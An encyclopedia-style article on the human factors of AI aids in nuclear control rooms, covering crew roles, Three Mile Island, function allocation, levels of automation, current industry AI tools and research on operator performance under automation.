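# Human factors of AI in nuclear control rooms

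## Control rooms, their operators and the AI now offered to them

The human factors of AI in nuclear control rooms is the study of how operators work with AI aids, which are software built on machine learning or a language model that diagnoses faults, predicts what the plant will do, recommends steps or takes them itself. It is part of human factors engineering, the design of equipment, tasks and procedures around what people can reliably perceive, decide and do. An AI aid should be judged by whether operators perform better with it than without it, which cannot be determined by testing the software alone. A program that identifies the right fault 95% of the time may still be useless if operators ignore it, or dangerous if they stop checking it.

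### The crew and its procedures

A crew consists of the licensed operators and their supervisor who run the plant together on one shift. For a plant with a single operating reactor, US federal rules require at least two people with an operator's licence and two with a senior operator's licence. The two reactor operators work the panels, typically with one handling the reactor and its cooling water and the other handling the turbine, the feedwater and the electrical supply. A supervisor with a senior licence directs them, and a shift manager is responsible for the whole plant. US crews can also call on a shift technical advisor, an engineer who checks the crew's interpretation of events without working the panels. Outside the control room, field operators open valves and inspect equipment at the crew's request.

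During normal operation, the crew mostly monitors the plant. Operators hold the reactor at steady power, log readings, test standby pumps on a schedule, approve maintenance work and hand over to the next shift. Accidents are so rare that most operators experience one only in a full-scope simulator, a replica of the control room that runs on a model of the whole plant.

When an alarm sounds, an operator acknowledges it, calls it out to the others and turns to a written procedure. An alarm response procedure lists the likely causes of one alarm, what to check and what to do at once. An abnormal procedure covers a disturbance, such as the loss of a pump, that the plant can keep running through or that calls for an orderly shutdown. Emergency procedures apply once the reactor has tripped (its control rods have dropped in and stopped the chain reaction) or emergency cooling has started, or when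 either should have happened but did not.

A crew may go through all three in a steam generator tube rupture. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. It flows through thousands of thin tubes there, and the water around them boils into steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water escapes into the steam side and may then reach the open air through relief valves.

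The first sign of a leaking steam generator tube may be a single radiation alarm, and the operator follows the alarm response procedure and checks other radiation monitors. If the leak is small enough for the ordinary make-up pumps to replace the lost water, the crew follows an abnormal procedure, estimates the leak rate and carries out an orderly shutdown. In a full rupture, pressure falls, the reactor trips, emergency pumps start, and the crew opens the emergency procedures. It works through a general procedure for any reactor trip until the readings point to a tube rupture, then moves to the procedure for that accident. The crew has to find the broken steam generator, close it off, cool the reactor through the intact ones, lower the reactor's pressure to match the pressure on the other side of the break, and stop the emergency pumps, which would otherwise keep feeding the leak. Time is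 limited because the broken steam generator is filling up.

### Three Mile Island

Human factors became a licensing matter in the United States because of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where the crew reasoned sensibly from what the panels showed. On 28 March, the pumps that fed Unit 2's steam generators stopped and the reactor tripped. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours.

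A light on the panel went out when the valve received the electrical command to close. No indicator showed the valve's actual position, so the operators took the dark light to mean that it had closed. No instrument showed how much water remained around the core either, so they judged that from the level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling water. The system was losing water, but steam forming elsewhere in it was pushing up the level in the tank, and the operators concluded that the system held too much water. They had been trained to avoid filling it completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the core boiled dry and melted.

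In its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the field's professional body, says that inadequate training and poor attention to displays directly caused the crew's failure to recognise the loss of coolant. Besides the missing indications of valve position and coolant inventory, it cites a third design failure, many similar alarms that the operators could not tell apart. The society has a professional interest in this explanation, but the rules that followed bear it out fairly closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, hired the society, under its earlier name, to investigate design shortcomings across US commercial reactors. Federal post-accident requirements, 10 CFR 50.34(f), now call for a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles, and specifically for a direct indication of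 relief valve position and an unambiguous indication that the core is short of cooling. The NRC's Standard Review Plan, which its staff follow when they judge a licence application, has a chapter on human factors engineering.

The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures. Before the accident, they largely required the crew to identify which type of accident it faced and then pick the matching instructions. The later procedures also let the crew act on symptoms, such as falling pressure or an overheating core, so that a wrong diagnosis does less damage. This history matters for AI because a diagnostic aid again presents the crew with a named accident. The aid is also one more indication on the panel that operators can misread, taking "no fault detected" to mean "no fault" just as they misread the dark light.

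### Four terms for the operator's side of the problem

*Situation awareness* is the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next. In a tube rupture, an operator notices that one steam generator's level keeps rising although its feedwater valve is shut. She understands that the extra water is coming from the reactor, and she expects the steam generator to overfill unless the crew lowers the reactor's pressure. Noticing, understanding and predicting can each fail separately, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators read the pressuriser level correctly but misunderstood what it meant.

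*Workload* is the mental demand of an operator's current tasks. It is low at four in the morning at steady power and very high three minutes after a trip, when the operator is checking dozens of indications, answering the supervisor and acknowledging alarms. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), two human factors psychologists at the NRC, write in their overview *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that automation tends to widen this swing. It removes routine work, leaving long spells of low engagement with sudden spikes in workload when something goes wrong. They report this pattern in today's plants and expect more of it in new designs.

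An operator is *out of the loop* when he has stopped following the process because automation runs it, and is therefore slow to take over. Suppose an automatic controller has held a steam generator's water level steady for months. A valve begins to stick, and the controller compensates by commanding a wider and wider opening, so the displayed level stays flat. When the controller reaches its limit and hands control back to the operator, he has to work out what has been happening, and for how long, while the level is already changing.

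*Calibrated trust* means relying on an aid when it is likely to be right and checking or refusing it when it is not. For example, an operator might have a diagnostic aid trained on tube ruptures at full power. If her trust is calibrated, she takes its diagnoses seriously at full power. During start-up, when the plant behaves differently, she checks the radiation monitors herself before closing off a steam generator. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that too little trust can lead to unnecessary interventions and too much can let a fault go undetected. They base this on expert judgement and give no measurements of how large either effect is.

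### Four kinds of AI aid

The aids give the crew different kinds of output, which affects how easily the crew can catch a mistake. The tube rupture illustrates these differences.

| Kind of aid | What the crew would get in a tube rupture | How the crew could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | The name of the fault and of the steam generator that has it | Compare with radiation monitors and water levels |
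| Prediction | The minutes left before that steam generator fills up | Make a rough calculation, or wait and see |
| Procedure support | The procedure and step that now apply | Read the entry conditions in the procedure |
| Automatic control | A pump or valve that the aid has already adjusted | Watch how the plant responds |

One tool for diagnosing faults is PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory. Enlit World reports in *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* that Argonne engineers have combined it with a language model, which explains the faults PRO-AID finds to operators in plain words, to help them identify problems faster. PRO-AID had not reached a commercial nuclear plant by April 2025, according to a press report relayed by the technology news site Slashdot.

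Prediction is closer to daily use. In boiling water reactors, where the core makes the steam, plant staff must keep the fuel within thermal limits, which cap how hard any part of the core may run. The company Blue Wave has an AI application that forecasts those limits. It won an award from the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, has a more ambitious predictor, a digital twin, which is a simulation that takes in live readings from the reactor's sensors and predicts its behaviour. Modern Power Systems' *The first nuke experiments of their kind in the USA* notes that the researchers use the twin from a laboratory next to the reactor facility.

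Procedure support has the fewest finished products. A program that only retrieves documents is a borderline case, and becomes procedure support once it tells an operator which instruction fits the current state of the plant. Automatic control, by contrast, has been used in nuclear plants for decades, where conventional controllers hold water levels and conventional logic trips the reactor. Controllers that have learned their behaviour from data or simulation are new. For any of the four kinds, designers choose separately how much of a task to automate, which is called the level of automation.

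### What plants use in October 2026

Most American plants now have some AI, but very little of it is in the control room. An *IEEE Spectrum* report from autumn 2026, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), found that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI that year and most took it up. Plants use it mainly to search records, file paperwork with the regulator and find out how similar problems were solved before. *Spectrum* stresses that the language models of the two main suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, work under human supervision and are kept well away from plant operations.

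The document assistants arrived first at Diablo Canyon in California. A manager there estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, and called the new tool a "copilot", not a "decision-maker", according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). Trey Lauderdale, who runs the tool's developer, Atomic Canyon, told the reporter there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* gives the tool's stated goal as cutting a search from hours to seconds.

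Atomic Canyon (2026) has since announced the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, for plants across North America. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. NIVA answers plain-language questions with citations to the source records, and it searches past incidents at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. Constellation Energy, which owns 26 reactors by the company's count, is among the users. The case for NIVA rests partly on staffing. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes a shortage of engineers just as demand for nuclear power grows. Availability across a fleet doesn't show that staff use the tool regularly, and neither availability nor regular use shows that its answers are right. In September 2025, Nuclear News reported that nuclear AI products still lacked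 standard benchmarks, a gap that Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory had agreed to work on.

Sorting defect reports is the other large use. Plants write a condition report for every problem, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced staff sort them by urgency. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* (2024) reports that this costs the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and describes an early sorting tool from Idaho National Laboratory. The consultancy ScottMadden also cites engineering uses, including image analysis that shortens weld inspections and software that optimises the arrangement of fuel in the core. At least one fleet has used the fuel software for several operating cycles, with documented savings in fuel. ScottMadden considers these physics-based uses better proven than the rest, but they serve engineers and inspectors, and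 a control room crew would not consult them during an alarm.

The assistants are separated from plant controls, but their answers can still affect the plant through an operator's actions. If someone on shift asks a document assistant what a pair of odd readings means and then acts on the reply, the assistant is in effect a diagnostic aid. NIVA is moving in this direction. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting module to guide users through technical questions and plans a pilot before the end of 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium in March, already listed decision support among the project's aims. The slides also carried a notice that every screenshot showed unverified output.

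### What developers are trying out

The plan closest to a working control room is a partnership between Nuclearn (2026) and GSE Solutions, which makes the simulators that many plants train on. Under the plan, announced in August 2026, GSE will add AI tools for instructors, who could describe a training scenario in ordinary language and receive an automatic summary of how the trainees performed. Nuclearn will use simulator access and data to build "AI-assisted operator decision support" and tools that look for early signs of equipment trouble or drift from procedures. A simulator is a sensible place to start because it can reproduce accidents that almost never happen in real plants. However, the announcement is only a statement of intent, with no results with crews and no details of what the decision support will show an operator or when.

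Automatic control has gone further on a much smaller reactor, Purdue University's PUR-1. Purdue's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* presents it as the country's first reactor test bed for AI tools, digital communication and cybersecurity methods, with a view to future reactors that might be run together from one distant control centre. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test in July 2026. The laboratory's team, working with Purdue and the University of Illinois, calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to Indiana through a link between computers in Idaho, the reactor and a cloud service in Virginia. The team began with a conventional digital control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves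 by trial and reward, and ran it within a simulation of the reactor's physics.

The controller held PUR-1's power steady and smoothed out small fluctuations without anyone moving a control rod by hand. The reactor's safety systems could override it at any time. The result is encouraging for commercial control rooms mainly on the engineering side. PUR-1 is a low-power reactor that generates no electricity and has no steam generators, and holding it steady is much easier than managing a steam generator tube rupture. Idaho National Laboratory does not report how well an operator could follow what the controller was doing, or how quickly one could have taken over.

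## Deciding what the AI does and what the operators do

Whether an operator can follow an AI controller, or take over from it, depends partly on which jobs the designers gave it. Human factors engineers use the term function allocation for deciding whether people, automation, both together, or the physics of the plant will carry out each plant function. The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) urged designers to involve human factors specialists from the start, because later advice may come too late to change the main decisions.

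### A procedure for dividing the work

The design team starts by listing what the plant has to achieve, such as generating electricity and protecting the public from radiation. It breaks each goal into smaller functions until it can assign each one to a person or a machine. The main safety functions are controlling the chain reaction, cooling the fuel and containing radioactive material. These are then divided into more specific functions. Cooling the fuel after a tube rupture, for example, includes feeding water to the intact steam generators and releasing steam from them. The list has to cover accidents as well as normal operation.

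The team then asks whether full automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. Both questions go back to *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, which Pulliam, Price and colleagues wrote for the NRC in 1983. Dickerson draws the answers as a decision tree in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, a set of slides from the NRC's research office. If full automation is both mandatory and achievable, the system runs without an operator. If it is mandatory but not achievable, the team automates what it can and allocates the rest. If it isn't mandatory, the team identifies what people must do, and can then automate all of the remaining functions, only those that machines do better, or none of them.

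The IAEA group gave designers criteria for sorting the functions:

- **Automation must do it.** The function demands more speed, accuracy, repetition or data processing than people can manage, or an error would be severe or impossible to correct.
- **Automation does it better.** People could do it, but the work is long, monotonous or risky.
- **People should do it.** The function needs flexibility or inference from incomplete evidence, as in an accident that nobody foresaw.
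- **Both share it.** Automation detects and announces a condition, for example, and the operator judges what to do.

Pulliam and colleagues' method also compares how well people and automation would each perform a function. If one would do it well and the other badly, the team must choose the one that would do it well. If both would do it well, the team may prefer whichever is slightly better, and if both would do it badly, neither allocation is acceptable. An AI aid is hard to compare in this way because its performance depends on how closely plant conditions resemble its training data. A diagnostic aid might be the right choice at full power but not during start-up.

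The first set of assignments is a hypothesis that the team has to test. It has to add up each operator's work and check whether one person could do it all under the worst conditions. It also has to check whether the operator would have enough to do to stay attentive on a quiet night, since the IAEA group considered both too little and too much work to be design faults. If either check fails, the team reassigns functions and repeats the checks.

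One of the group's principles is especially difficult for AI aids to meet. If possible, a task given to automation should not go back to the operator when the automation fails. The task was usually automated because it exceeded what a person could do, and by the time the automation fails, the operator will be out of practice. Relying on the operator to take over is therefore a weak fallback unless the designers can show that the operator has the time, information and skill to do so. Where a handover is unavoidable, the group wanted systems to fail gradually.

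This procedure suits a new plant better than an old one. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) points out that an operating plant usually buys a commercial control system that it can configure in only a few ways. The team, from Idaho National Laboratory, also found few published American examples for designers to copy and little guidance on how new automation changes teamwork within a crew. It tested its own version of the procedure with Constellation on a first-of-a-kind digital upgrade of safety-related controls.

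### The Fitts list, ten levels and four stages

The oldest tool for comparing people with machines is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control. Fitts considered people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. He considered machines better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once.

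Kovesdi and colleagues still consider the list a useful start but raise several objections. Most real functions need people and machines to cooperate, and which of them does better depends on the situation. Designers may also automate whatever is technically easy and leave the operator with unrelated leftover tasks. The list is also old, and a machine-learning aid that recognises a tube rupture from hundreds of sensor readings now does the pattern recognition that Fitts reserved for people. It is much less clear that such an aid can improvise when a fault doesn't resemble anything in its training data.

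Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table applies the scale's usual wording to one task, closing off the broken steam generator.

| Level | What the computer does | In a tube rupture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The operator finds the broken steam generator and closes its valves |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every steam generator that the operator could close off |
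| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shortlists two |
| 4 | Suggests one | It names steam generator B |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | It closes B's valves after the operator confirms |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in time | It starts a countdown, then closes them |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the operator | It closes them and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the operator if asked | The operator has to look up what it did |
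| 9 | Acts, and tells the operator if its own rules call for it | A message may or may not appear |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | The operator cannot intervene |

Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the two men wanted to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. They never meant the scale to guide system design, although many people later criticised it for failing to do so.

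*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a single number for the whole system does not show which parts of the task the machine has taken over. One aid might filter alarms heavily and leave the rest to the crew, while another might show every alarm but recommend a procedure.

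Automating the early stages of a decision, such as filtering information, calls for more caution than it usually gets. Suppose an alarm filter hides a radiation alarm because it resembles earlier false ones. The operator still formally makes the decision, but from evidence the filter has already selected.

### Allocating the work in a tube rupture

If a steam generator tube ruptures, the crew has to stop the leak before that steam generator fills with water. The division of work below assumes a current pressurised water reactor and an AI that is only allowed to advise.

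| Function | Who does it | What the AI aid adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Conventional instruments raise alarms and operators interpret them | A warning that several small changes together suggest a leak |
| Reactor trip | The conventional protection system, with the operator as backup | Nothing |
| Choice of procedure | The crew, from the entry conditions | A suggested procedure with the readings that support it |
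| Isolation | Operators, following the procedure | The name of the steam generator that it believes has the leak |
| Cooling | Pumps or natural circulation move water through the core, while the crew removes heat through the intact steam generators | A forecast of temperature, pressure and time left |

The reactor trip is the easiest function to assign. It has to happen quickly and existing equipment does it reliably, so giving it to AI would add a new way to fail without solving a problem. Detecting faults is a better use of AI, since a small leak may shift several readings slightly before any one reaches its alarm limit.

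Choosing the procedure and finding the broken steam generator both require a diagnosis, which is where an aid could be most helpful but also most misleading. The crew should keep both decisions, but it needs to compare the aid's answer with the radiation monitors and water levels. Otherwise the aid will in practice make decisions that are formally assigned to the operators.

In their literature review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, NRC staff Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) use the same accident, a steam generator tube rupture, as their example. They assign cooling to natural circulation, the flow that arises because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. They are right that the operator does not need to control this flow, but it carries heat away only as long as the intact steam generators can absorb it, so someone still has to supply them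 with water and release their steam. In many tube ruptures the reactor's main pumps also keep running, and natural circulation takes over only if they stop.

The review calls natural circulation an inherent safety characteristic in this example, but elsewhere describes it as something passive safety features use. An inherent characteristic is a property of the reactor or its materials that removes a hazard by itself. A passive feature is an engineered system that works through gravity or another natural effect, and people can still disable it, as in the review's example of a maintenance error that leaves a bypass valve closed. Designers who allocate cooling to "physics" must therefore also decide who checks the valves and who monitors whether the water is moving.

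### What changes if the aid may act

To isolate the broken steam generator, the operator stops its main feedwater, closes its main steam isolation valve, steam line drains and blowdown valves, and redirects auxiliary feedwater to the intact steam generators. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take these steps while the operator concentrates on harder decisions. The IAEA group would probably have agreed, since it wanted designers to automate the most prescriptive procedures first.

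This is a good argument for automating the valve movements, but not for having an AI aid choose the steam generator. Once an operator has chosen B, conventional logic should close the known set of valves in a fixed order, because engineers can test it much more completely than an AI aid. This split leaves the uncertain part of the task to the crew and still saves them work when they are busiest.

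Designers could still let the aid both choose the steam generator and close its valves. If it wrongly picks an intact generator, the crew loses one route for removing heat while the broken one keeps filling. The operator can notice the mistake before touching a valve if the aid only advises, but if it acts first, he has to discover the mistake after the closed valves have changed some of the readings he would use to check. If the aid stops halfway, he also needs to know which valves it has moved.

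At level 5, often called management by consent, the valves stay open until an operator approves closing them, so a busy operator who doesn't respond causes a delay. At level 6, a form of management by exception, the valves close when the countdown ends unless an operator intervenes, so they can close without approval while the supervisor is on the telephone to a field operator. For a step as consequential as isolation, consent is the safer choice unless the designers can show that waiting for it would take too long.

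### Fixed allocation and allocation that shifts

So far, either the operator or the machine has performed each function throughout the accident, an arrangement engineers call static allocation. In dynamic allocation, work moves between operator and machine as conditions change. The allocation is adaptive if the machine makes the change and adaptable if the operator does. During a tube rupture, an adaptive system might take over feedwater control when it detects that the operator is overloaded. In an adaptable system, the operator would hand over feedwater control with one command and take it back with another.

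An adaptive system needs a trigger for shifting work between the operator and the AI. The trigger might be the operator's performance, such as slow responses or missed steps, or a physical sign of strain, such as heart rate. It might also be a change in the task, such as alarms arriving faster than a set rate, or a plant event, such as a reactor trip. The system can measure the trigger continuously, or designers can set thresholds in advance from simulations. Dickerson and colleagues describe a method from device assembly in which a robot takes on more of the work when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, then gives it back once the person recovers.

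Adaptive allocation can be useful in an emergency, when operators may be too busy to ask for help. But they must also notice that responsibility has shifted, when they have the least attention to spare. Adaptable allocation avoids that problem but gives operators one more decision to make. A switch triggered by the reactor trip is a reasonable compromise because it always happens at the same point and crews can practise it. The NRC's guidance doesn't yet deal properly with triggers or changing operator roles, according to an earlier agency report that the review cites.

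### How strong is the evidence for shifting the work?

The NRC staff review, published on 31 December 2025, strongly favors dynamic allocation. It examined whether research since 1983 had made the methods behind the agency's guidance outdated. The reviewers searched three databases with 64 keywords, removed duplicates, and screened 8,729 records by title, 2,088 by abstract and 638 in full. The final set contained 123 sources, including some found through reference lists.

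Just over 39% of these sources described qualitative frameworks, which sort allocations by description, and nearly 25% described quantitative ones, which use measurements or models. About 27% mixed the two, and Dickerson's slides put the remaining 10% in neither group. The slides report no meaningful link between method and publication year (r = 0.04, p = 0.61). They don't rank one kind of method above another, but they suggest using qualitative methods for early design and measured data later. They also suggest that dynamic allocation needs at least some measurement.

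Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop. Dickerson and colleagues write that all 111 advocated dynamic allocation and presented evidence that it was better than static allocation. The claimed benefits include better situation awareness, more manageable workload, less loss of skill and smoother handovers.

That would be remarkable agreement, but the article gives readers no good way to check it. The main text doesn't report how many of the 111 sources ran an experiment comparing dynamic with static allocation, how many participants those experiments had, how large the effects were, or how many tested professional operators rather than students. The selection rules admitted theoretical and conceptual papers, which may argue well for an idea without measuring anything. Even a "quantitative" framework may rest on a computer model with no human participants. The article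 also mentions a few framework papers that offered no evidence for any strategy, which is hard to reconcile with the word "all".

The search was also limited because the team, to keep the work manageable, left out the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 records. The team gives function allocation and levels of automation as examples of such broad topics. Checking reference lists added 44 suitable sources, but this method tends to find work that researchers in the same circle already cite.

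"Dynamic" also covers both adaptable automation, where the operator controls the change, and adaptive automation, where the software does. Most of the papers favored operator control, and Dickerson's slides list adaptable automation, as opposed to adaptive, as the most common strategy. The review therefore gives more support to a button that lets the operator delegate feedwater control than to software that takes it away. Even the button's benefit to a nuclear crew is a hypothesis to test in a simulator, though it is a sensible one to test early.

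### Do levels of automation help designers?

The review also reports overwhelming support for moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6. That advice is useful to designers only if the level of automation helps predict how operators will perform, which researchers have disputed for years.

The exchange that best sets out the disagreement appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* recounts that David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop levels-of-automation scales, opened a special issue on the subject. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but he wanted to improve the scales. In his later slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he describes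 levels as a basis for conceptual design. He argues that researchers need fuller accounts of how people respond to each level before they can build detailed design frameworks.

Kaber argued for keeping the scales partly because they are convenient and nobody has a better replacement. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent years on simulator studies of complex process control, disputed both reasons in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They argue that a convenient model that predicts poorly is a bad basis for safety-critical design, even if there is no replacement.

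Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence concerns a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on degrees of automation. Only four of the experiments had participants who were not students, and in one of those four, military personnel worked on tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. Across these five studies, they found no consistent relation between the amount of automation and task performance, workload or situation awareness. They accept that the level of automation may predict performance in simple settings.

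Practitioners had also grown impatient with levels of automation. A 2013 report for the US aviation regulator described airlines that had written fixed levels into their policies and then dropped them. Pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

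Jamieson and Skraaning are persuasive about prediction, but their evidence is weaker than their tone suggests. Five studies could easily miss a real effect, especially since some were probably small because expert participants are scarce. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the ranking method they borrowed from the meta-analysis to make the comparison. The workshop story involves only one room of engineers and is weak evidence about human performance.

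Kaber's defence holds up better if the levels are used only to specify what the aid may do. An operator, a programmer and a regulator can all understand from "Level 5 for isolation" that the aid must wait for approval, which is worth writing down precisely. But the label doesn't show whether the operator will check before approving. It also leaves open two questions that Jamieson and Skraaning met when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants: whether the crew should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that coordinates them, and whether one operator should talk to the agent privately or everyone should hear the exchange. In a tube rupture, those choices could determine whether a colleague hears the aid name the wrong steam generator.

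### Leaving the safety claim with conventional systems

Designers can also reduce how much depends on the AI. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for July's PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety, Bye (2026) considers basing the claim that the plant is safe on conventional systems. Developers would then not have to prove the AI itself safe to the same standard. Bye takes the idea from the safety researcher R. Winther, who distinguishes a safe AI from the safe use of an AI.

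Bye, who works on the Halden research project in Norway, gives the example of a machine-learning controller for the level in a chemical plant's tank, where a classic controller could not be used. Engineers could limit such a controller to a few inputs and outputs and test it for that one job. If it still failed, a separate safety system would deal with the consequences. These safeguards matter because AI developers may be pleased with answers that are right 94% of the time, while nuclear process control, by Bye's account, works with failure rates of around one in a million.

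Keeping an AI aid separate from the protection system guards against the aid's errors better for a reactor trip than for isolating a steam generator. If the aid is wrong about a tube rupture, the protection system will still trip the reactor because it doesn't use the aid's answer. But the aid can also influence the operator, who might isolate the wrong steam generator on its advice. Conventional equipment may not prevent this, because the operator is using a proper control for an action that is sometimes correct.

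The safety claim for an aid that gives advice depends on the crew and its procedures. It holds only if operators perform at least as well when the aid is wrong as they would without it. Designers could add a conventional check, such as requiring a high radiation reading from a steam generator before accepting a command to isolate it, but a failed radiation monitor could then delay isolation when it is needed.

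Bye is also wary of hidden links between AI tools and the control loop, his term for everything that directly influences the plant in real time, including the operators. A tool that searches old event reports is fairly harmless when an engineer uses it in an office, but it joins the control loop if someone connects it to online advice for the control room. Bye wants no AI in that loop without human oversight, and he asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

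### What "autonomous" could mean

Some designers of new reactors want AI to do more than advise operators or act with their approval. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) describes microreactors, small transportable units for remote communities, with little or no staff on site. Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable where the worst possible accident would harm few people, such as on a satellite or at a remote underground site. He expects ordinary industrial plants to still need human oversight.

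The word "autonomous" can describe very different systems. Dickerson and colleagues call even passive safety features a form of autonomy, though one without intentions. They distinguish agentic AI (software that pursues goals with some independence) from advanced adaptive automation by whether the machine has authority to decide. People could therefore call a reactor autonomous either because natural circulation cools it or because an AI chooses its emergency procedure. Operators of the first reactor would need to see whether the water is flowing, while operators of the second would need to judge a decision, possibly within minutes, and have some way to reverse it.

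The NRC has begun to address this question. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, written with NRC staff, surveys concepts for highly automated, nearly autonomous and fully autonomous operation. It does not assess whether existing guidance is adequate, which it leaves to later work. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists RIL 2026-02, dated 1 May 2026. Its title indicates that it characterises the human factors of autonomous operation in advanced reactors and assesses what technical basis the agency still needs. A companion letter on function allocation, RIL 2026-05, is to recommend guidance, but as of 27 August 2026 the NRC gave its publication date as "TBD".

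## Checking what more automation does to operators' performance

Operators of a nearly autonomous reactor would have little to do until something went wrong, and would then face the hardest part of the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony in her sense as a solution that increases the problem.

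### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, such as diagnosing an unforeseen fault. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Monitoring automation is hard because people are bad at attending for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers also installed the automation because it does the job better than operators do, so operators are poorly placed to judge whether it is doing the job well. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the plant, and the automation has removed most of the routine work that maintained both. Operators therefore need more training as the automation becomes more reliable, because they take over less often.

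Suppose a diagnostic aid has correctly identified the leaking steam generator in every simulator exercise for five years. The crew used to compare radiation monitors and water levels itself, but now the crew mostly confirms what the aid displays. Then a tube breaks during start-up, when the aid performs badly. The crew has to make the comparison itself, in unfamiliar conditions and with less recent practice than a crew that never had the aid.

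Bainbridge argues that more automation makes operators worse, but does not test this in an experiment or estimate how much worse they get or how much automation it takes. Hollnagel and Dekker extend the argument to training, procedures and design, which human factors engineering also relies on. A team that writes longer procedures because its operators are out of practice could therefore run into the same kind of irony.

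### The lumberjack model

Human factors researchers later turned the argument into a testable prediction. As a task becomes more automated, performance improves and workload falls while the automation works. When the automation fails, performance drops further than it would have with less automation, because the operator has lost situation awareness. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

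The main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised in their dispute with Kaber. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes its method. All but one of the meta-analysis team co-wrote that paper. Each of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The team counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within one stage of the task, or if it covered later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

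Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. It compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, a correlation that ranges from +1 (the orders match) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one order reverses the other), and averaged the results.

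| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

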